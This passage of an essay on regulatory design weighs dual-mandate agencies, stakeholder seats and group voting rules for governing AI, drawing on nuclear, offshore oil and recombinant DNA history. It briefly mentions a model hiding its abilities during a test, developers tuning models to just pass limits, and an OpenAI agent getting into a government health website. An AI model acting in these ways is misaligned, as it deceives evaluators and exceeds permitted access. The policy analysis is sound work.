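The three agencies are famous partly because things went wrong. To test whether such agencies do worse in general, Carrigan used ratings that White House budget officials gave to nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He took the part of each rating that measured whether the programme had met its goals, and averaged these scores by agency, covering 1,062 programmes at 144 agencies.

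The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9 out of 100. The 11 that only regulated averaged 63.3, and the 95 that did no regulation averaged 56.2. The gap between the mixed regulators and all the others was 9 points. If the groups performed equally well, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for funding and for either political leaning or parent department.

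The ratings are an imperfect measure. Officials in the Bush administration gave higher scores to agencies with a conservative reputation, which is one reason Carrigan adjusted for politics. A Cato Institute review of his later book, *Structured to Fail*, points out that a heavy-handed regulator might score well if it destroyed an industry efficiently. The "other work" also included grants, research and public services, so the study covers many agencies that had no duty to promote the industry they regulated.

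Mixed regulators did about equally badly at both kinds of work, averaging 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest. This would surprise anyone who thinks such agencies sacrifice regulation to their other goals, and it also seems to conflict with Biber's theory. But the ratings covered only goals that someone could write down and assess, so they may have missed the kind of neglect Biber describes.

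Confusion among staff accounts for some of the gap. In government surveys, 29% of employees at mixed regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% at other agencies, but adjusting for this reduced the gap by only 14%. Carrigan suggests that much of the rest comes from the difficulty of coordinating jobs that depend on each other but have conflicting goals. For instance, offshore safety staff needed the geologists who valued the oil fields. Separating the two groups clarifies each one's purpose but makes it harder for them to share what they know.

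Carrigan therefore cautions against assuming that splitting an agency will always solve the problem. The 9-point gap comes from comparing different agencies, so it doesn't measure what happened when governments split them. Carrigan and Poole list duplication, turf wars and lost information among the drawbacks of separation, and the Interior Department had experienced all three before 1982.

A regulator with no promotional duties can still neglect one danger in favour of another. Carrigan and Poole describe research by Sharon Gilad on two financial regulators, in Britain and Israel, that each had to keep banks from taking excessive risks and protect customers from unfair sales. Politicians and the media pressed both regulators to focus on customers, whose problems were more visible. The Israeli regulator resisted, but the British one embraced the change and paid less attention to the banks'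 risks, which left Britain more exposed to the financial crisis. An AI regulator could face a similar choice between handling everyday complaints about chatbots and preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

### The harm of refusing

Strictly separating promotion from safety also has a drawback, because blocking a useful technology can kill people too. If a new reactor replaced a coal plant, it might prevent 40 deaths from air pollution over its lifetime, while its own accidents would cause one death on average. A regulator that counted only deaths from reactors would conclude that refusing a licence saved one life, although the refusal would lead to 39 more deaths overall.

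Biber's theory suggests that a regulator responsible only for safety will tend to be too cautious. Everyone can see an accident at a plant the regulator approved, but no one can identify the people who fell ill because a plant was never built, so their families won't testify at a hearing. An agency that Congress judges by the number of new plants has the opposite incentive, to be too lax.

US nuclear policy has moved in this direction. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. An executive order of May 2025 went further by directing the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, health and the environment. It also set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and gave the NRC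 until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules.

The ADVANCE Act is easier to reconcile with a firm safety standard than the executive order is. A regulator can cut needless paperwork, or choose the cheaper of two equally safe designs, without accepting more danger. The executive order could let a larger economic benefit justify a larger risk. Its deadlines are also easy to measure, and Biber would expect an agency to meet such targets by neglecting something less measurable, such as the thoroughness of a review. It will take years to find out whether safety suffers, because companies have to build and run the reactors first.

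A safety regulator may not need to argue for the benefits of nuclear power, because the Department of Energy, nuclear companies and their customers already do. But someone needs the power to act when the regulator is too cautious. Congress could keep that power by setting the acceptable level of risk in law and leaving the regulator to decide only whether a reactor meets it.

### Putting the offshore agencies back together

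The government has reversed part of the split in offshore oil. In July 2026 the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, signed an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration, while keeping revenue collection separate. The order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to companies' operational failures rather than to the structure of the old service, and criticises the two bureaus for duplicating managers, computer systems and support staff.

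The point about duplication is consistent with Carrigan's findings. The point about the companies is less convincing, since a safety regulator exists largely to catch companies' failures. It is also strange that the department is keeping revenue collection separate while merging leasing with safety. By Carrigan's account, revenue collection had little effect on safety regulation even when one agency did both. Leasing and safety staff worked together much more closely, so a drive for more drilling is more likely than revenue collection to influence safety decisions. The order presents the merger as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance" agenda.

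*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated offshore regulation after the spill have warned that the merger could weaken safety and environmental oversight. Congress has paid less attention. Some lawmakers seemed unfamiliar with the plan when they discussed it in April, according to *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs*, an article republished by the Office of Rep. Huffman (2026). The new agency's director must report on its safety and inspection programme within a year, but having no accidents in that time would show little, because major spills are rare.

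### Where to put a regulator for AI

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills proposed by members of Congress that would create a federal regulator for advanced AI. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would all put the regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

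The Commerce Department's basic legal duty is to foster, promote and develop American commerce. Putting a safety regulator there would give the secretary a dual mandate, even if the regulator itself did not have one. Carrigan and Poole note that almost every department has missions that compete with regulation. Whether the secretary's dual mandate matters depends on who makes the important decisions. Offshore inspectors carry out thousands of inspections a year, most of which never reach a cabinet secretary. But only a few companies release frontier models, and a decision to block a release would almost certainly reach the top of the department.

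Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary for AI security would license independent organisations to assess developers, but the secretary would decide whether to suspend a company's AI development because it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* adds that the secretary would appoint the under secretary without needing the Senate's approval. An official who wanted to stop a release would therefore have to persuade a superior whose job includes helping the industry grow. Sponsors have since revised the bill, and this would be one of the more valuable things to change.

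Congress could let an official or board with a fixed term block a model, and bar the secretary from dismissing them without good cause. Carrigan and Poole warn that such protections don't guarantee independence, especially if politicians control the budget. Fees from developers would reduce that control, though some scholars worry that fees make capture by industry more likely. Carrigan and Poole found little evidence either way. Alternatively, the Commerce Department could keep the technical work and a separate agency could hold a veto, as the Fish and Wildlife Service does in effect for endangered species.

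The bills also differ in what happens when the regulator can't decide. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer needs approval before releasing a model, so indecision would delay the release. If the government can only block releases, indecision lets the model go out. A licensing system is therefore safer when a regulator is short of staff or information, but it is also more likely to cause harm through excessive caution. It would create a visible queue of models, and Congress might judge the regulator by how long that queue is.

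None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws. This is a change from the summer, when the FRONTIER Act was part of a package that would have put frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Leaving the state laws in place keeps a second set of overseers in case the federal one favours growth. Developers would face some duplication, as is usual with this kind of safeguard.

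Australia is planning a narrower regulator. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, the government announced that it would introduce compulsory safety and security rules for frontier AI companies. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. The new regulator would enforce these duties, and the existing AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.

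None of the six duties involves promoting AI, so this design avoids the simplest form of the dual mandate. But it separates the people who can punish a company from those who best understand its models, which could cause the kind of coordination problems that led to the creation of the Minerals Management Service. The law could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator and the institute to share incident reports and test results from the start.

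The government has not yet decided which companies the rules will cover, what counts as a serious risk or how large the penalties will be. It will also have to decide how to account for the benefits lost when the regulator delays a model. One option is for the industry minister to publish an estimate of those benefits whenever there is a delay, while the regulator still makes the decision. This would show what is lost through caution without requiring the regulator to promote the companies it polices.

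## Who gets a seat and who chooses them

The regulators proposed in Australia and the United States would leave decisions about AI developers to officials. There are three main arguments for giving other groups seats too. Different groups know different things, so a mixed body should overlook less. People who bear a risk have a claim to a say in whether others may impose it. And members from many backgrounds should be harder for an industry to capture than members who share the same training and career prospects.

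Genetic engineering is a good test of these arguments, because a group of scientists and then a group of residents considered much the same question within two years. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying new genes might escape from a laboratory and make people ill.

### The scientists' meeting at Asilomar

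In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that looked most dangerous. The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume them. Donald Fredrickson, who later that year became head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, describes the meeting in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991).

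Berg settled the invitation list himself. Almost everyone on it was a molecular biologist, about 90 of them American and 60 from twelve other countries, and no organisation sent delegates. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended, and a few lawyers gave talks. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technique wisely on their own, but the participants never formally discussed it. On the last morning they agreed overwhelmingly that work should go ahead with safeguards, and only four or five opposed the organisers' closing statement. The next day a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

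These scientists had paused their own research, so they were not acting only in their own interest. But when Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked which members of one panel had handled germs that could cause an epidemic, the panel members admitted that they had too little experience. The scientists also disliked the prospect of outside control. According to Fredrickson, the lawyers' warnings about liability and regulation made the participants more determined to unite and finish the job themselves.

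### Nine residents of Cambridge

Harvard's plan to build a recombinant DNA laboratory brought the dispute to Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and asked for a review board.

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members and explained his reasoning in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of biologists because the dispute had started among biologists and few had an open mind. The nine residents he picked included a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who served as secretary to a hospital board, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor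 (Cramer, *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*).

Sullivan described all the board's members as laymen, although many worked in health. They weren't all neutral either. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of the local biotechnology industry, describes one member, the Tufts University researcher Sheldon Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People. The board was temporary and no group had elected its members, so it was closer to a jury than to a multi-stakeholder body.

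The board could hire consultants and ask for laboratory plans and reports from the universities' safety committees, but its power was only advisory. Sullivan gave it two months, but it took five. In January 1977 it recommended allowing experiments in "P3" laboratories, which have the second-highest of four levels of containment, under the NIH guidelines and some extra rules. In *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton considers the most important extra rule to be a requirement to use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, prominent Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work, though Meselson thought this rule was stricter than necessary.

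The council then rejected a complete ban proposed by the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, and unanimously adopted the board's recommendations, as Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. It also created a permanent five-member Biohazards Committee and prohibited experiments that needed the highest level of containment. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT who had helped organise Asilomar, complained that the city now forbade work that the NIH allowed.

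### What the residents added

The Cambridge board only modestly supports the claim that mixed groups know more. Its chairman, Daniel Hayes, said the extra rules came from reports by other groups and that the rule on weakened bacteria came from a University of Michigan study. The residents mostly chose among experts' existing ideas.

Local knowledge mattered more when the question became practical. The city reconvened the board in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge. Scheffler reports that the board's inquiry found wooden sewer pipes, more than a century old, that served homes near the site and often leaked into basements. Biogen confirmed that it would sterilise its waste before putting it down the drain. Laboratory workers had useful knowledge too. A survey of 150 technicians, students and others at MIT by members of Science for the People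 drew attention to poor safety training and a lack of clean places to eat. Cambridge later required the universities' safety committees to include technicians' representatives, according to the National Library of Medicine.

People outside the AI field would probably have similar strengths. A nurse who uses a model on a ward, or someone who lives beside a data centre, may notice problems that the developer has missed. But neither is likely to know whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test.

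People who bear a risk have a moral claim to a seat, whatever they know. Vellucci made this point by asking the dean of Harvard's public health school how he would feel if the laboratory were in his own town, and the dean said he would sympathise. The Cambridge board said yes to the laboratory, despite the common worry that people near a hazard will always refuse it. In neighbouring Somerville, about 200 residents came to a meeting about another company's laboratory in 1981, and the city was so reluctant to give a permit that the company gave up on the site. The cities differed in many ways, but one plausible reason for the different results is that the Cambridge board had months to study the question.

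This moral argument also covers people a refusal would harm, such as patients who might have benefited from drugs made with recombinant DNA. Those patients had no seat in Cambridge, and an AI body that seated only people who fear harm from a model would make the same omission.

The board argued in its report that its broad membership had protected it from capture, because it didn't worry about whether the universities would lose money or researchers, which it called the "empathy factor". But this independence didn't last. The Biohazards Committee lost so many members that by 1979 its chair doubted it could enforce anything, and the council had accidentally repealed the DNA rules in 1978. When Biogen arrived, Sullivan revived the committee and told it not to obstruct the industry. Cambridge had lost factories, and a new state law limited its property taxes. By 1982 even Vellucci privately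 told another company's chief executive that he would "roast" him in public but wanted him in the city.

Some of this change may have been sensible, because fears about the technique had faded and Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. But a mixed membership gives little protection when the official who appoints the members, or the whole community, comes to depend on the industry.

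### Public members on the federal committee

The NIH committee that adopted the Asilomar statement became known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. At first all its members were scientists. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the US health secretary, ordered it to add members of the public. About a third of the new committee's 25 members were non-scientists. Berg and others protested that laypeople would not understand the science, according to the National Library of Medicine.

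The feared obstruction did not happen. The NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and kept revising them every few months. The committee later oversaw the early trials of gene therapy, and a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society credits it with laying much of the groundwork for the field's success. This doesn't prove that the public members improved the committee's decisions, since nobody can compare it with one that kept only scientists as members.

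The NIH also requires each institution that does this research under its guidelines to have its own biosafety committee of at least five members, at least two of whom have no other connection to the institution. These outside members represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. But the institution chooses them, and they are easily outnumbered.

In 2018 the NIH and the Food and Drug Administration proposed ending the federal committee's reviews of gene therapy trials because the two agencies were duplicating each other's work, as Mezher reports in *FDA, NIH Look to Streamline Oversight of Gene Therapies* (2018). PRIM&R, an association for research ethics, supported cutting duplication but objected to narrowing the committee's mandate, because the government had created the committee to consider unknown as well as known risks. NIH (2019) ended the reviews anyway,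 renamed the committee NExTRAC, and broadened its subject to emerging biotechnologies.

The charter in NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* requires a majority of members to know the relevant science, while people who know about ethics, law or public attitudes may join "as needed". The NIH director appoints all members, and the committee takes up subjects on which the agency asks for advice.

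In May 2025 members received emails saying that the committee would close, and they held their last meeting that September. The government said it was closing the committee to save money, according to *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026), a critical report from the advocacy group Public Citizen. The charter lists the yearly cost as about $421,000, including staff. Confusingly, the NIH filed that charter only five days before the last meeting. By Abrams's count, the US health department closed 75 of its 273 advisory committees in 2025. An agency that can close its own advisory committee can do so when it doesn't want the committee's advice.

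### A lay majority by law

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has a firmer legal basis, since Parliament created it by an act of 1990. It licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos, and enforces the 14-day limit on growing embryos in a laboratory. *Schedule 1 The Authority*, the part of the act that covers membership, reserves most of the votes for lay members, people from outside the field.

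The health secretary appoints every member. The chair and deputy chair may not be doctors, people who work with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or people who have directly commissioned or funded research involving such work. Of the other members, at least a third but fewer than half must come from these groups. If there are twelve other members, four or five must be professionals, which leaves lay members with nine or ten of the fourteen votes. Anyone who has ever belonged to one of these groups counts as a professional, so a retired fertility doctor can't take a lay seat.

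Ministers fill the seats through open competition. The UK government (2024) advertised for one professional and three lay members, allowed two weeks for applications and planned to finish interviews about six weeks later. Appointees would serve for up to three years. A two-week window probably favours people who already follow public appointments.

Lay members can still have ties to the subject. Progress Educational Trust's *HFEA appoints new members* describes a group of appointments that included two journalists as lay members, one of whom was also a regional organiser for an infertility charity. Her experience was presumably useful, but patients didn't elect her and couldn't replace her. The HFEA's rule is therefore better at preventing control by the profession than at giving particular groups a voice.

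A similar rule for AI would need to define "professional" carefully. If the definition covered only engineers, a developer's investors, lawyers and large customers could apply for lay seats.

### How selection goes wrong

A company that chooses the members of the body reviewing it can avoid people who are likely to object. Park (2025), in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for 'More Inclusive' AI*, notes that AI companies have great freedom to decide who helps develop their systems, and warns that consultation can become "ethics-washing". The usual remedy is to have someone else appoint the members. *Shared Code*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, proposes councils of experts and members of the public. These councils would be independent of a company's leaders and might hold a seat on its board.

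Outside appointers can abuse their power too. Abrams describes how, in 2025, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed every member of the committee that advises on vaccines and replaced most of them with people Abrams considers unqualified or opposed to vaccination. Dividing appointments among several authorities would make this harder, as would limiting the grounds for dismissal. The grounds listed in the British act are long absence and being unable or unfit to serve, which leave some room for argument but don't include how a member votes.

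Organised groups also tend to crowd out people with a smaller or more scattered stake. A trade association can pay someone to attend every meeting, while each of a billion users has little reason to attend. A seat for "users" could easily go to a large corporate customer. One remedy is to recruit ordinary people directly. Denmark pioneered the consensus conference, in which a lay panel questions experts and writes a report. At Britain's first, in 1994, 16 lay people examined plant biotechnology. Lars Klüver of the Danish Board of Technology argued that such conferences give people with more diffuse interests a chance to be heard, according to Times Higher Education's *Lay panel to witnesses academic witnesses*.

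Berg's worry that laypeople lack technical knowledge is reasonable, but the Cambridge board suggests that time and access to experts can make up for much of that gap. A British citizens' jury on editing the genes of human embryos also heard from expert witnesses, one of whom explained the law and the existing alternatives, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Out and about UK citizens jury on genome editing*. Members should be able to choose some of the experts themselves, since whoever picks the witnesses can influence the answer. For an AI body, some of the evidence, such as details of how a model could help someone make a weapon, would be too dangerous to circulate widely, so its members would need security clearance or a technical staff they trusted.

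People who live abroad or haven't been born are harder to represent. A developer's models reach most countries, but a national body answers to only one. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests that councils could gather views from people around the world. For future people, the best available option is a guardian, such as the Future Generations Commissioner in Wales, who advises public bodies but can't overrule them. Nobody can ask future people whether their guardian is doing a good job, so it may be safer to protect them with a hard limit in the mandate than with a seat.

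Members may also drift towards the industry as they get to know its people or hope to work for it. Fixed terms, bans on taking industry jobs and rules on conflicts of interest can help. At the HFEA, a member with an interest in a licence must declare it and normally can't take part in the decision. If the member does take part, the decision is void. Shorter terms would give members less time to make friends in the industry, but also less time to learn. Staff representatives start out closer to the company, and the Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges that employees who stand to make a lot of money may not act in the public interest. None of these rules would have stopped the drift in Cambridge, which came from the city's need for jobs and taxes.

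### Choosing members by lottery

A lottery deals with two of these problems, because neither the company nor an organised group can choose the members. Organisers usually send invitations to random addresses, then draw a panel from the people who accept so that it matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region.

Small panels need matching because random selection can easily leave out minorities. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, a purely random panel of 12 has a 54% chance of including none of its members. For a panel of 100, the chance is below 1%. Even with matching, the people who accept are likely to have more free time or stronger views than those who refuse.

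In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. A survey company recruited the participants to roughly match the adult population in age, sex, income and region. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles drawn from the statements with broad support.

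The trial showed that a developer can turn the views of ordinary people into training material fairly cheaply. It was a much weaker test of shared control, because Anthropic decided what to ask and what to do with the answers. The participants voted online rather than meeting to question experts, and they had no say over whether to release a model. If a body chosen by lottery had that power, it would also have an accountability problem, because voters could not remove a bad member as they can a bad politician. Such a body would probably work better for a single difficult question, as in Cambridge, than for continuous supervision of a company.

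### The cost of deciding together

Even well-chosen members may find it hard to agree. Henry Hansmann, an American legal scholar, developed this objection in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), which asks why most firms are owned by a single group, usually investors. Whichever group has control, the others must protect themselves through contracts. He argues that the best arrangement minimises the sum of what contracts cost the groups without control and what exercising control costs the group that has it.

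The second cost rises when the people in control want different things. They take longer to decide, form factions and sometimes make choices that are bad for the group as a whole. Suppose six members of a board of eleven would each gain 1 from a proposal and the other five would each lose 3. The proposal passes six to five, despite a net loss of 9. Hansmann points out that the owners of worker-owned firms tend to do similar jobs, like the partners in a law firm, as we would expect if disagreement is expensive.

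Carlo Borzaga and Silvia Sacchetti, economists who study cooperatives, reply that excluding groups has drawbacks too, because those in control can abuse their position. They also point out that some cooperatives successfully share control among several groups. Most of these cooperatives are much smaller than an AI developer and have less at stake, so their success shows that shared control is possible, but not that it would work at OpenAI or Google.

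Hansmann's own accounting partly supports their reply. A corporate customer can negotiate a contract or switch to another developer, and an investor can sell. The victim of a cyberattack that a model made possible can do none of these things, and a lawsuit may come too late. The case for a seat is therefore strongest for groups that contracts and ordinary law can't protect, and weakest for investors and large customers, who are often the easiest to recruit.

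A body's scope and membership can also make agreement easier. The Cambridge board considered only the danger to public health and left aside what it called the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering. Sullivan had also avoided appointing delegates from the opposing camps. Both choices helped the board agree, but they limited what it could consider and who was represented on it. A body that weighed innovation, safety, equity and sustainability would have much more to disagree about.

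### The complaint in 2026

In the October opinion piece *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that the public has almost no part in current decisions about AI. A few executives and officials make these decisions in private, and both groups have financial or political reasons to go faster. The White House Accord came out of a meeting between President Trump and company leaders, and the companies are designing their own standards body. Austin wants arrangements that are representative, transparent and accountable.

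Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. These majority views conflict with the administration's emphasis on speed.

But pollsters asked people what the rules should be, and people can support stricter rules without supporting public seats on a governing body. Congress could satisfy all three majorities by passing a law and leaving officials to enforce it. The figures are better evidence that elected politicians are not doing what voters want than that stakeholder seats would fix the problem. The case for seats would be stronger if people still distrusted the officials after Congress had acted, or if the law left officials to make trade-offs the public had never voted on.

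## How a group turns four goals into one decision

Officials and stakeholders both need a rule for turning their judgements about a model into a decision. Which rule they use can matter as much as who the members are, because the same judgements can lead to a full release, a limited release or no release, depending on the rule.

Suppose a developer has finished a model, and a body must choose between releasing it now, releasing it to a limited group of users after more tests, and not releasing it. The members agree on a score from 0 to 100 for how well each option serves each goal. The scores here are invented.

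| Option | Innovation | Safety | Equity | Sustainability | Total, equal weights | Total, 40% on innovation | Total, 40% on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 90 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 55 | 62 | 50 |
| Limited release after tests | 65 | 65 | 50 | 45 | 56.25 | 58 | 58 |
| No release | 10 | 95 | 30 | 80 | 53.75 | 45 | 62 |

### Adding up the scores

The last three columns are weighted scores. To calculate one, the body multiplies each goal's score by that goal's weight and adds the results:

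total = w₁ × innovation + w₂ × safety + w₃ × equity + w₄ × sustainability

The four weights add up to 100%. With equal weights, limited release wins narrowly. If innovation gets 40% and each other goal gets 20%, releasing now wins. If safety gets the 40% instead, not releasing wins. Members who agree on every fact about the model could therefore reach any of the three decisions, depending on how they weight the goals.

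A body can check how fragile its result is by varying the weights, which analysts call sensitivity testing. If innovation, equity and sustainability equally split the weight not given to safety, releasing now wins when safety's weight is below about 22%, limited release wins between about 22% and 31%, and no release wins above about 31%. Because limited release wins only in that narrow range, members who chose it based on the equal-weight total should be fairly cautious about that choice.

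Jensen said managers need a rate of exchange between goals, and the weights provide it. With equal weights, one more point of innovation makes up for one less point of safety, however low safety has already fallen. Members therefore have to believe that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. They also have to notice how widely the options' scores vary on each goal. In this example, innovation scores range from 10 to 90 and equity scores only from 30 to 60, so innovation has much more influence on the ranking even when the weights are equal.

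Weighted scores are easy to manipulate when the totals are close. If someone raised the innovation score for releasing now from 90 to 96, that option's total would rise to 56.5 and it would win. The person who drafts the list of goals can shift the result further by splitting one goal into two. If innovation is split into "new capabilities" and "speed of access", and all five goals are then weighted equally, innovation gets 40% of the weight, though no one voted for that. Both tricks are harder when the people who set the scores don't also set the weights.

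### Limits and priorities

A hard limit, like a catch limit in a fishery or the 14-day rule for embryos, eliminates options before anyone adds up their scores. In the example, a minimum of 60 for safety eliminates releasing now. The body still needs another rule to choose between limited release and no release, and equal weights would favour limited release. With a minimum of 70, the only option left is not to release.

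Members who use a hard limit have to agree on where to set it, but not on how much a point of safety is worth. The drawback is that developers have an incentive to do just enough to meet the limit. If it is 60, a developer whose model scores 58 will work hard to reach 60, perhaps by preparing the model for the test, but has little reason to go on to 80.

Several limits together can also rule out every option. If safety must score at least 70 and equity at least 40, no option passes, because the only one that meets the safety limit, not releasing, scores 30 on equity. The body still has to choose an option, so its mandate should specify which limit to relax.

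Under the strictest kind of priority order, the body compares the options on the top goal and moves to the next goal only to break a tie. It would then choose no release if safety came first and release now if innovation did. Ties are rare on a 100-point scale, so the lower goals would almost never affect the decision. Limited release can't win under any strict order because it comes second on all four goals.

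Few people who say that safety comes first mean it literally, since that would keep every aircraft on the ground. A more practical ranking sets a level at which each goal counts as satisfied. If a safety score of 60 is enough, the group chooses limited release when innovation is the next goal, and chooses not to release the model when sustainability is. Members have to agree on both the order and the levels, and an advocate of a lower-ranked goal can try to get around the order by presenting that goal as a higher-ranked one. For example, a developer could describe an early release as a safety measure because it lets security teams find a model's faults sooner.

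### Vetoes and votes

Under consensus, every member has a veto. Suppose four members each defend a different goal. The defenders of safety and sustainability will veto both kinds of release because keeping the model unreleased serves their goals best, so the model will not be released.

Now suppose the developer may release the model unless all four members agree to restrict it. The defenders of innovation and equity will veto both a limited release and a refusal, so the full release goes ahead. The two cases differ only in the default. The MONITOR Act would set the first default, and a law that only lets the government block releases would set the second.

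Vetoes work better when members accept any proposal that is good enough instead of comparing each one with their favourite. A safety defender who only wanted a score of at least 60 would let a limited release through. Members can also bargain, such as by supporting a release in exchange for a promise of cleaner power. But anyone who likes the default can get it by refusing to agree, and anyone who doesn't mind waiting can hold out for concessions.

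With a majority vote, members don't need to agree on scores or weights, but the result can depend on the form of the ballot. In the example, the four members split two to two on every pair of options. If a fifth member joins who likes limited release, the compromise, best, it beats each alternative by three votes to two when members vote on the options in pairs. But if each member votes once for a favourite, limited release comes last with one vote, and the other options get two each.

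The order of votes can matter too. Consider a different body with three members:

- One prefers releasing now, then limited release, then no release.
- One prefers limited release, then no release, then releasing now.
- One prefers no release, then releasing now, then limited release, perhaps because limited access would give too much power to the few organisations that got it.

Two of the three members prefer releasing now to limited release, two prefer limited release to no release, and two prefer no release to releasing now, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then matches the winner against the remaining one, the option that enters last always wins. A chair who knows the members' views can therefore arrange the order of the votes to get a particular result.

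### When a majority contradicts itself

Bodies often have to establish facts before they decide. For example, three members might be allowed to approve a release only if they find that the risk is low and the safeguards work.

| Member | Is the risk low? | Do the safeguards work? | Approve release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

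Each member is consistent, but the group isn't. A majority affirms both conditions for release, and a majority opposes release.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem also affects rules other than majority voting. They considered rules that accept any combination of consistent individual judgements, treat all members equally, and decide each question by the same method, using only the votes on that question. No such rule can guarantee that the group's judgements on connected questions like these will be complete and consistent.

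So the body has to give something up. If it votes on the two findings and lets them decide the release, it approves a release that two of its three members oppose. Member B could prevent this by pretending to think the risk is high. If the body votes only on the release, it refuses the release but can't give a consistent set of reasons that its majority accepts, which would be awkward for a regulator that has to defend its decisions in court.

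Voting on the findings is also the more permissive method when a release has to meet every condition. If a majority thinks a model meets all the conditions, each condition has a majority too, but each can also have a majority when no majority thinks the model meets them all. A body that votes on two findings can prevent this by requiring more than three quarters of the votes for each. Fewer than a quarter of the members then reject each finding, so more than half accept both. With four findings, the threshold has to be more than seven eighths, which on a small body means unanimity.

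Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, had proved a better-known result about rankings in 1951. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of members' rankings into a consistent group ranking and also satisfy these conditions:

- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how the members order those two.
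- No member's preferences always become the group's preferences, whatever the others think.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule works for every possible set of rankings, but it doesn't prove that a particular body will run into trouble or that group decisions are arbitrary. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting avoids circles if the options lie along a line and every member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Release decisions may often be like this, with full release at one end and no release at the other. The circle above arose because one member put the middle option last.

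The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings. A weighted score uses the size of the differences between options, so the theorem doesn't apply to it if a point of safety is comparable with a point of innovation. If the scores are only rankings expressed as numbers, the four goals are like four voters and the theorem does apply. The theorem doesn't support using a single metric either, because judging everything by one goal satisfies the first two conditions only by making that goal a dictator over the others.

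### Choosing what to do with radioactive waste

Governments have used combinations of these rules for decisions at least as contentious as a model release. For about thirty years, Britain failed to find a permanent solution for its most radioactive waste. Protests ended several schemes, and in 1997 the government rejected an underground laboratory at Sellafield, a nuclear site in Cumbria, which left it with no plan. It then set up the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM), which began work in November 2003. The members came from scientific, social, economic and environmental backgrounds, and they could only advise.

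CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) describes how the committee reached its decision. The committee began with 15 options. It dropped four that were treatments rather than complete solutions and split storage into temporary and permanent, which left 12. It then applied ten hard limits. An option could fail, for example, if nobody had shown that the concept worked, if it broke an international treaty with no prospect of change, or if it put future generations at greater risk than the generation that had benefited from nuclear power.

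Eight options failed, including sending the waste into space, burying it in ice sheets and storing it forever. All the members agreed on seven of these, and two dissented on the other. The committee divided the four remaining options into 14 variants of storage, deep burial and, for less dangerous waste, shallow burial.

The committee then used weighted scoring. It drew up 11 main criteria, divided into 27 narrower ones, from what the public and interested groups said mattered to them. Specialists scored the options, and the committee set the weights in public. Before setting them, it heard from four citizens' panels, people living near nuclear sites, 15 schools and several thousand people who worked through a discussion guide in groups.

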